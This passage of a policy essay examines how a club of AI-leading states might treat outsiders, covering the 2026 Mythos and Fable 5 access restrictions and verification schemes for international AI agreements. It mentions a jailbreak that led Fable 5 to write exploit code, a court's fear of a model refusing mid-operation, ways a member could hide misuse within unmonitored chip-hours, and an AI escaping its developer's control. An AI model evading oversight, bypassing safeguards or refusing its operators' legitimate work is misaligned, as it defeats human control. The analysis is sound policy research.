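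Errors could limit this, since a threat based on a debt the model invented would be useless, but they could also hurt people. Just Security notes that nobody can properly test predictions about what a person will do. If a model labels someone a future attacker and no attack follows, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's plans. Analysts may also trust confident answers too readily. Errors are likely to be worse for people who write in a dialect or joke in ways the model misreads, because when analysts check a second message, the model may misread it in the same way.

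### Whose privacy counts

American law treats messages differently depending on whose they are. The FBI scandal under Section 702 was about searches for Americans. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, lets agencies collect communications abroad in bulk, without naming a target and without court supervision. The NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas under a programme called SOMALGET and kept the recordings for 30 days, as Just Security reports. The Bahamas was a friendly country, and its callers had no vote in the United States.

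The safeguards that AI could weaken also mostly protect Americans. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst must request the name to see it. A model might identify the person from the surrounding details, leaving no record of a request. The concern in Just Security is mainly that Americans would lose protection they have now. A civil servant in Belmar never had most of that protection, although a 2022 order gives people in some countries a way to complain.

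AI contracts show the same preference. In May 2026, Anthropic and the American government were completing a classified agreement that would let the NSA keep using the company's products, but not on Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials said the agencies were comfortable with this limit because the law already restricted how they could gather information on Americans. A similar limit for foreigners would keep the NSA from using the products for its job, which is to read foreigners' messages.

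A government understandably protects its own citizens first, since they fund it and can vote it out. But this gives the most protection to the people best able to punish misuse. Members of an AI club might extend their protections to one another's citizens, which would be a real improvement for those citizens. Everyone else would be in roughly the same position as the Bahamas was, unless they could switch to another supplier.

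### A lead of a few months

Outsiders might not have to wait long for another supplier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. AISI's 2026 estimate of the lag in hacking was four to seven months. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the gap has grown. Both leads are much shorter than the four-year American nuclear monopoly and the half-century during which Crypto AG's customers bought rigged machines.

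A short lead should limit some kinds of abuse. If Arden threatens to cut off Belmar's AI services, and Belmar can download an open model almost as good by the summer, Belmar has little reason to give in. Belmar could also use the open model to find and fix the flaws that Arden had been exploiting. A club that expected to lose its advantage soon would have to think about how its victims would treat it afterwards.

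The same short lead could push the club to act quickly. If open models will soon find the same flaws, the chance that unused access survives a year might be only 0.1, or 0.05 if Arden uses it. In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, with the same value of 50 and discount of 0.9 as before, waiting is then worth 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.05) × 50 = 2.25, compared with 27 in the earlier example of long-lasting access, so even a small gain would justify acting now. Truman resisted similar arguments about the bomb while American intelligence expected the monopoly to last for years, but nobody could honestly promise the leader of an AI club that much time.

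Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the club wants to do. To coerce a victim by withholding a service, the club must keep its lead for at least as long as the victim can hold out, which is difficult if the lead is only a few months. To copy a ministry's files, it needs the lead only while it copies them. A short lead therefore makes open coercion less likely but does little to discourage quiet theft, the kind of misuse that the surveillance record documents best.

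The published estimates may also understate the club's lead. If researchers count from the day a closed model goes on sale, they miss any time when its developer or a government was already using it privately. The 30 days of early access in the American scheme would turn a gap of four to seven months into one of five to eight. Belmar would also need chips to run an open model, and many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, whose supply of chips Amodei's coalition would restrict. So the club could lengthen its own lead. Anything it had copied in the first few months would stay in its files for later models to read.

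## How have governments treated restricted AI models so far?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. Over the following months the United States government fought the company in court, reportedly used the model for intelligence work, and barred all foreigners from the model's successors for eighteen days. These events show who got access first and what happened to allies when the US government changed its policy. They can't show how members of a club would treat one another, because no club of states existed and one government made most of the decisions.

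### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, all of them American, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had one as good. The model had already found thousands of flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

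By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

This early evidence favors the defender. The first known use of this exclusive capability was to repair software used worldwide, and a fix to an operating system protects Belmar's port as well as an American bank. However, the figures come from Anthropic and could not include flaws that a user had kept secret for other purposes.

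Anthropic chose who got access to the model, though it consulted the American government before expanding access. On launch day, it disclosed that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. It wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind.

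### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when it launched Glasswing. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reports. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label.

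Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in California called the first "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law behind the second covers the risk from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

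The appeals court's reasoning is directly relevant to whether AI systems could replace employees who refuse orders. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation and cause deaths.

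Any commander would fear a refusal that endangers soldiers, but a refusal in another operation might prevent an abuse. The Pentagon may now exclude a supplier partly because its model could refuse. The White House had already gone further on 5 June, when it directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It is harder to rely on developers to restrain an AI club when governments treat such restraint as a defect in the product.

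Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not have helped Belmar. Its limit on autonomous weapons would have protected foreigners too, probably more than Americans, because American forces seldom fight at home.

### What the NSA did with Mythos

The evidence about intelligence use is much weaker, because nearly all of it comes from anonymous sources. Later in April, Axios cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Axios also reported that British intelligence services had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

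Some of the NSA's work was defensive. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An American official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that, by the official's account, the agency's own testers had been using Mythos to check the security of internal networks. Both accounts could be true if the networks the testers broke into were classified, though Warner's sounds more alarming.

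In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources were "people familiar with the arrangement". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as targets in its headline, but the article claims only that Mythos could be used to break into networks there. It adds that nobody knows whether the engineers take part in live operations. It is also unclear whether "offensive" here means copying files, which most states tolerate, or damaging machines, which they don't.

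If the reports are right, the NSA had Mythos within weeks of its release and was using it to break into foreign networks within about two months. That supports the view that the surveillance record is more than an analogy for this part of an AI club's conduct. It doesn't show abuse in any of the three senses. The NSA is allowed to spy on foreigners, it hadn't promised anyone that it would keep Mythos out of that work, and no one has accused it of using the results to make threats. The reported restriction on using Anthropic's products on Americans' data doesn't conflict with this, since it doesn't cover foreigners.

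### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to tell the company that it would need a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and that it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. According to News Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an enemy's military could use for intelligence.

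The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the order and the shutdown, which are the best-documented events in the affair.

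The reason for the order is harder to establish. Anthropic and the administration agree that the order followed a warning about a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote publicly that Amodei had dismissed the problem as minor and refused to fix it. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

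Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, the order kept very little from foreigners that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, so an independent repeat would be useful.

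A second explanation for the order has even less support. One unnamed person told Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). That would be a serious reason, because a rival could use a model's answers to train a copy. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

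Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies two standards that the government might have been applying. Under the first, it restricts a model only if the model gives an adversary something new, so Anthropic's tests, if sound, would count heavily against the order. Under the second, it restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. That would make the tests irrelevant, but it would also let the government restrict nearly every advanced model. Hoefer thinks the second standard is more defensible than its critics admit, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. He also observes that it is easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

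The order's legal basis was also uncertain. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that foreign customers receive the model's answers, while the model itself stays on American servers. It is debatable whether that counts as an export. A congressional letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), called the order a significant new use of export-control powers. The order ended before any court had to decide the question.

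### London, Brussels and Ottawa

Britain had as strong a claim to an exemption as any country, since it belongs to the Five Eyes and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a report in The Telegraph that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for one, and that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance". The British government denied that Starmer had sought an exemption, according to *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026), a short article on an investment website. The denial is weak evidence because prime ministers do not like to admit that a request was refused, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence too.

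Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the American order took that access away within days. According to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026), the EU was also lobbying for an exemption.

Most other responses warned about dependence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because so much could come to depend on one provider. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, asked Washington to drop the order, arguing that it hampered people who find and fix flaws.

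The practical damage was probably smaller than this suggests. The Next Web reports that British hospitals and banks had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it. Anthropic's older models kept running, and some early Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The allies' reactions therefore reflect their fears more than actual harm.

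Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 under an order meant to keep the hacking tool from foreigners, two unnamed people told Defense One. The Economist's source said the agency's testers lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Glasswing.

### Who got Mythos 5 back

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter also gave access to the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

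Anthropic announced on 30 June that the export controls on both models had ended. In the same announcement, it said that Mythos 5 was back only for "a set of US organizations" and that it was still working with the government to extend access to other American and foreign partners. Some reports say that Washington lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, while others describe Mythos 5 as still limited to Americans in July. Both are right, because the legal restriction ended before access returned to normal.

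| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American institutions |
| 1 July | General public | A set of American organisations, with others under discussion |

An update on 1 July says access to both models "is now restored", without specifying for whom. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1, for security professionals who qualify. The announcement does not mention nationality.

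Foreign partners therefore went without the model for at least part of the summer, although no law barred them from using it. The company was waiting for the government's agreement, and the government no longer needed an order to restrict access. Outsiders watching an AI club would have to look for this kind of informal control as well as formal bans.

### Leverage or caution

A critic can read the June order as a show of leverage. Three days before the G7 summit opened at Évian, Trump's government showed that it could cut the other members off overnight. At the summit, officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give only some countries access to the best models. Chatham House expected the discussions to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

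Coercion needs a demand, though, and none of these reports describes Washington asking an ally for anything in return for access. An exemption for Britain would have been an obvious bargaining chip, but officials reportedly refused to discuss one. The lack of a known demand is only moderate evidence that Washington was not seeking leverage, because governments make such demands privately. If a government seeking leverage would have kept its demand secret half the time, hearing of none doubles the odds that it was not seeking leverage.

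Several other facts suggest that the government was acting out of ordinary caution. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only target. American officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Bloomberg's sources in a story carried by Fortune (2026). That is roughly what happened. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the restrictions ended eighteen days after they began.

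This reading is weakest at explaining why nationality was the test. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a British one, so a government worried only about the jailbreak would have restricted everyone. Nationality was most likely the test because export law was the tool available, and export law is about foreigners. By 26 June the test had changed. A French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, but the French government could not. That too has an innocent explanation, since Washington can punish an American company that lets a model leak more easily than a foreign ministry that does the same. But the new test still ranked allied governments below private American companies.

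The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may also have played a part. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the company was already a target of the administration before the order. Sacks denied any connection. A judge found in August that the Pentagon's designation was retaliation, which makes his denial harder to accept, although that was a different department using a different law.

In June, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, dedicated research teams and a significant share of computing power for government tests. It describes some of this as a continuation of earlier work. Like the voluntary 30-day scheme, the earlier access would lengthen an AI club's private lead even if no one decided to exclude outsiders.

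Hasty caution, exercised through a law written for other purposes, explains the record better than a plan to pressure allies. This counts modestly in the defender's favour, because a government with a valuable capability and anxious allies did not visibly trade access for concessions. But Belmar would have lost the model on 12 June whatever the motive. The only parties seen to help restore access were an American company and American officials, while the allies' complaints had no known effect. The foreigners shut out included staff of safety institutes such as Britain's, who were almost the only people abroad to have examined these models closely. If outside checks can be cut off like this during a scare, those outside a club could not count on having one when they most wanted it.

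All of this evidence comes from one administration and mostly concerns one company that it disliked. The models were also much less powerful than transformative AI and had close substitutes, so there was little temptation to use them as leverage. Restraint in those conditions is weak evidence of how a government would act under greater temptation, as Stimson's change of mind about reading other people's mail suggests.

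A Chinese case would be more informative than another American one. In June, while Washington was restricting Mythos 5, anyone could still use the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 freely. Chinese developers may have had less to lose by sharing, since their models were behind. Any limits that Beijing sets on releasing models abroad would help to show whether a government with different laws and allies also gives foreigners the lowest priority once it has a model worth withholding.

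## Could an AI club's rules supply the limits that spying lacked?

When the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026, no agreement obliged it to consult them first. An AI club could have such an agreement, and three proposals describe their rules in enough detail to test. They involve three tasks that are easy to confuse: verifying that nobody builds forbidden AI, verifying how members use the AI they are allowed to have, and protecting countries outside the club. A club could prevent every forbidden training run without knowing what its members did with existing models. Even if it did know, it could still let them spy on outsiders.

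### Who would be in charge

Scher and colleagues would give control to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The Council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system day to day. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run on site. The coalition would try to recruit nearly every other country, but the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. If Belmar joined, it could recommend changes, which the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

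The nine founding members of Forethought's project would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that are essential to making chips. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take ordinary decisions alone. Releasing a model, constraining the principles it follows or enforcing the project's rules would require two-thirds of the votes. The other members would have at most 48 per cent between them, so they could never penalise the United States against its will.

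Washington might even reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. The plan offers 23 per cent of the shares to later members and to companies, but companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the full 23 per cent, and only voting shares counted, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty text omits this safeguard.

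The third proposal is an outline rather than a draft treaty. It would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few guarded sites under one international body. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. States would run approved tasks on the body's computers, and the body could restrict the access of any state that broke the rules. A large minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could also switch the computers off remotely. The low threshold is meant to stop a majority from shielding a dangerous project. But in a club of 30, nine governments could coerce the other 21 by turning off computers they depended on.

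| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Shared compute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see how members use AI | Inspectors see the type of computing, with less access at sensitive sites | No one specified | The body, which monitors all use |
| Who can stop it | The Council, if Washington and Beijing agree | Two-thirds of votes, or founders' leaders with shutdown switches | The body, or about 30 per cent of members |
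| What non-members get | Almost no AI chips, but possibly rented computing under supervision | If in good standing, profits, access to some models and a promise to respect sovereignty | No defined benefits, and pressure to join |
| How a member leaves | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its large chip clusters | No withdrawal clause | No stated procedure |

### Finding a forbidden training run

Training a powerful model takes many chips or a long time, and the methods for verifying development depend on this. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They calculate that 100,000 H100s could pass their upper limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours, but 16 would need two years. Intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 such chips, while clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. The largest clusters are the most dangerous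 because they could pass the limit fastest, but they are also the easiest to detect.

The AI chip supply chain also makes inspection easier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each controlled item of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Inspectors who start at the factories can follow most new chips to the buildings that house them.

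They then have to rule out forbidden training in those buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they do, the operator can argue that too few unexplained chip hours remain for a forbidden training run.

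Suppose Arden has a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which provide about 7.3 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors confirm how 99 per cent of those hours were used, 73,000 remain unexplained. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a training run at the upper limit needs about 280,000, so Arden can't have completed one that month. It could complete one by spreading it over four months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of unexplained hours or check more closely.

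Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips. When separate groups train one model together, they must repeatedly exchange corrections to the numbers that make up the model. Suppose the model has 100 billion numbers, each correction takes two bytes, and the cable between the groups carries one gigabit per second. One exchange takes about 27 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges take about six months. A finished model needs to send and receive little more than text, so the same cable would barely slow it down.

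These methods have known weaknesses. Newer ways of training across many sites need less communication, and *Mechanisms to Verify* rates the whole task as difficult. Scher and colleagues say the computing needed to reach a given ability has also been falling about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a cheat would need only a twenty-seventh as much. Scher's group therefore wants to restrict research into better training methods too, which is harder to police than a building full of chips. Still, a club with enough political support could probably make a large secret project very risky.

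### Why use is harder to check

Arden could easily read Belmar's mail within the chip-hours that inspectors can't explain. At the earlier estimate, a small commercial model could read all 10 million intercepted messages for $6,000. If all of that money went to renting chips at $2 an hour, the job would take 3,000 chip-hours. The 73,000 chip-hours that Arden could not use for a forbidden training run would be enough to read every message 24 times.

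The restricted cable wouldn't help either. At four bytes per token, all 10 million messages would pass through it in about a minute and a half. Arden might not need a monitored data centre, because Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 of those chips could process the whole store in about eight days.

Some methods of checking development are also designed to reveal nothing about use. Belfield describes a system in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared training, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. Operators might accept this system because it protects companies' secrets and patients' records, but it also hides what a spy agency does with its chips.

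Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. They also expect intelligence agencies and armed forces to object to monitoring, so their draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Those checks are meant to find forbidden AI work, which would not include using a permitted model to read another government's letters.

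A club that wanted to check use would first have to define misuse. A training limit is a number, but whether Arden may read a cable could depend on why it wants to. The same cable might help it find a secret weapons plant or win a fishing dispute. Inspectors would therefore need to see the cable, what Arden asked the model, and perhaps what Arden did with the answer.

*Mechanisms to Verify* suggests some ways to get closer. One is to keep the model in a secure data centre and monitor everything that happens there. Another is to build models that refuse to violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report, think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. But the Pentagon has already treated a model's possible refusal as a reason to exclude its supplier, so a club could not assume its members would accept such models.

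The most attractive idea may be an AI inspector that all sides trust. It could read the sensitive records and report only whether a member had broken a rule, so foreign officials would see nothing else. This could give Belmar the evidence it needs while protecting Arden's secrets. But it would require technical progress that nobody can promise, and Belmar would have to trust an inspector that Arden's experts had probably helped to build.

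### Verification by spying

Inspectors can examine declared sites, but Scher and colleagues rely heavily on members' intelligence agencies to learn about undeclared ones. Their draft protects national technical means, as the 1972 missile treaty did, but it defines the term to include hacking and signals intelligence as well as satellites. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's collection when it served verification and complied with international law.

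It is unclear how that would apply to a break-in. Suppose Belmar has joined the agreement, and its engineers find Arden's hackers in a data centre. Removing the intruders may interfere with verification, but leaving them alone would let them copy the hospital records on the same network. The reference to international law doesn't settle the matter, because lawyers disagree about whether hacking to copy data is legal.

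The draft would also give the United States and China, the two leading intelligence powers, more information than they have now. The technical body would pass them everything it received, unfiltered, including inspection results and the location of every large cluster. Each would need this to check that the other was not cheating. But the information would also help anyone planning to hack a third country's data centres. American agencies misused UNSCOM's access in Iraq in a similar way. Scher and colleagues still rely on national agencies, partly because an international body with comparable intelligence capabilities would be unprecedented.

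To verify that its members comply, a club that forbids dangerous AI needs the surveillance that its critics distrust. Critics who want someone to check the club also depend on information its members would rather hide, and some of it may have to come from leaks or a rival's spies. It is more useful to ask whether the club can limit what members do with the information they collect for verification. Such a limit would be hard to police, as the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking was.

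### Arden reads Belmar's cables

Suppose Arden belongs to the club and Belmar does not. Arden's intelligence service secretly uses the club's model to translate and summarise Belmar's diplomatic messages before a negotiation over fishing rights.

Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, this would probably break no rule, because Arden is using an existing model and isn't training another. Inspectors might see that the chips were running a finished model, but that is allowed. The whistleblower rules cover only breaches of the agreement and other activities that seriously risk human extinction, so they wouldn't protect an employee who revealed the operation, and they wouldn't have protected Katharine Gun.

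Arden could even claim to be helping the club. The draft encourages members to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI work in countries outside the agreement, and a diplomatic message might mention a purchase of chips. The requirement to respect international law should count against that excuse, because treaties protect diplomatic correspondence. But because Belmar is not a member, it would have no formal way to complain. If it joined, it could complain about how Arden was applying the agreement, and Arden would have five days to explain itself. But if Arden were the United States or China, it could block any penalty, because the Council decides by consensus and the draft does not make an accused member stand aside.

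The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. But its strict inspections don't show that the coalition would treat outsiders well.

In Forethought's project, if Belmar were in good standing, it could cite the promise to respect its sovereignty, but Arden could argue that copying messages doesn't break that promise. The company running the data centre might notice the work, but the draft doesn't require anyone to inspect the records. Five of the nine founding members already share signals intelligence with each other, so the governments best placed to find out might be reading Arden's summaries.

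If someone did object, enforcement would take two-thirds of the votes, which the other members could reach against Canada but not against the United States. The founders' leaders could use the shutdown switches instead, but that would be an extreme response to a spying scandal, since it would also cut off hospitals and companies that used the model. Forethought mentions a milder arrangement, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States might find that easier to accept, but the others could not stop its half of the computing.

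Belmar would also have to be careful about retaliating. A non-member that carries out a cyberattack on a member can lose its good standing and therefore its share of the profits. The draft has no matching penalty for a member that attacks a non-member.

Of the three proposals, the shared compute body would be the most likely to catch Arden, and the only one that would probably do so through routine monitoring, because it would check everything that passed between its models and the outside world. Arden might describe the job as routine translation, but a reviewer who saw the text would probably recognise a foreign ministry's letters. The body could then cut Arden off from its best models, and later from all of them.

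Even there, the outcome would depend on what the members had approved. They might allow intelligence work against outsiders, since many of them do it already. If they prohibited it, Arden could still use an older model on a few chips of its own. To discover that Arden had stolen Belmar's messages, the body would also have to read them, along with much of what its own members asked the models to do. An intelligence service with one agent among the reviewers could learn more than Crypto AG's machines revealed. The proposal relies on oversight by national authorities, checks like those in elected governments and fixed terms for leaders to keep the body honest, but it offers no solution to this danger.

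Belmar has no vote in any of the three systems and no independent tribunal to hear its complaint. To protect it, a club would have to forbid such spying explicitly, let someone Belmar trusted examine the records, and keep the offender from voting on the penalty. Powerful states have seldom accepted that much scrutiny of their intelligence services. Without it, Belmar has little reason to be reassured by D3, the defender's premise that a club would act under agreed rules.

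### Leaving the club

A member that disliked a penalty could also try to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None listed conditions under which the whole treaty would end, and most of their exit rules dealt with a single state wanting to withdraw before the goal was achieved. A right to withdraw makes states more willing to join but limits how much outsiders can rely on the rules.

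Scher and colleagues would make leaving difficult. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and cite extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its facilities.

Finke recommends only four months' notice, for an agreement that limits the computing used in training. He imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members tied to a longer notice period might fall behind while they waited. A single notice period can't fully protect members from an outsider's breakout and also protect everyone else from a member's breakout, which is the purpose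 of the 12 months and the surrender of chips.

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally can't leave such a treaty on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. It could also leave if all the parties agreed. But the arrangement is only interim, and members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The club might therefore be able to renegotiate its promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty just when it had become powerful enough to break that promise safely.

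Legal terms may matter less for the strongest members. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the United Nations still does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate. Nobody could easily force the United States or China to surrender its chips. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations unless they had some technical means of stopping each other. He notes that members might hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt the others' work by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention mutual shutdown switches as an option but leave them out of their draft.

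According to Belmar, even a strict exit rule has a gap, because a departing member might have to give up its chips but would keep any letters it had copied.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The existing arrangements do much less than any of the proposals would. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in a statement the next day, according to Reuters. Neither arrangement creates inspectors or limits what either country may build.

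An incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked networks in the other country, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the channel depends on one government choosing to tell the other. A government secretly reading Belmar's cables would have no reason to report itself, and Belmar isn't part of the channel anyway.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an understanding between the two countries on human control of military decisions. No written statement includes it, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers only the use of nuclear weapons, on which the two governments had reached an agreement in 2024, or also drones and cyberattacks. Because only one official has described the understanding, anyone who later alleges a violation will have much less to cite than the public pledge of 2015 provided.

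Even a clear and verified club rule would serve a different purpose from a rule on espionage. A human officer can order the theft of Belmar's letters as easily as an AI system can carry it out.

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their agreement in stages. In the first stage, the leaders of the United States and China would jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The second stage includes secure channels between senior officials, which the two governments have started on without making the promise. If the promise protected other countries too, it might cover an attack on the cranes in Belmar's port, but Arden could still copy the port director's letters.
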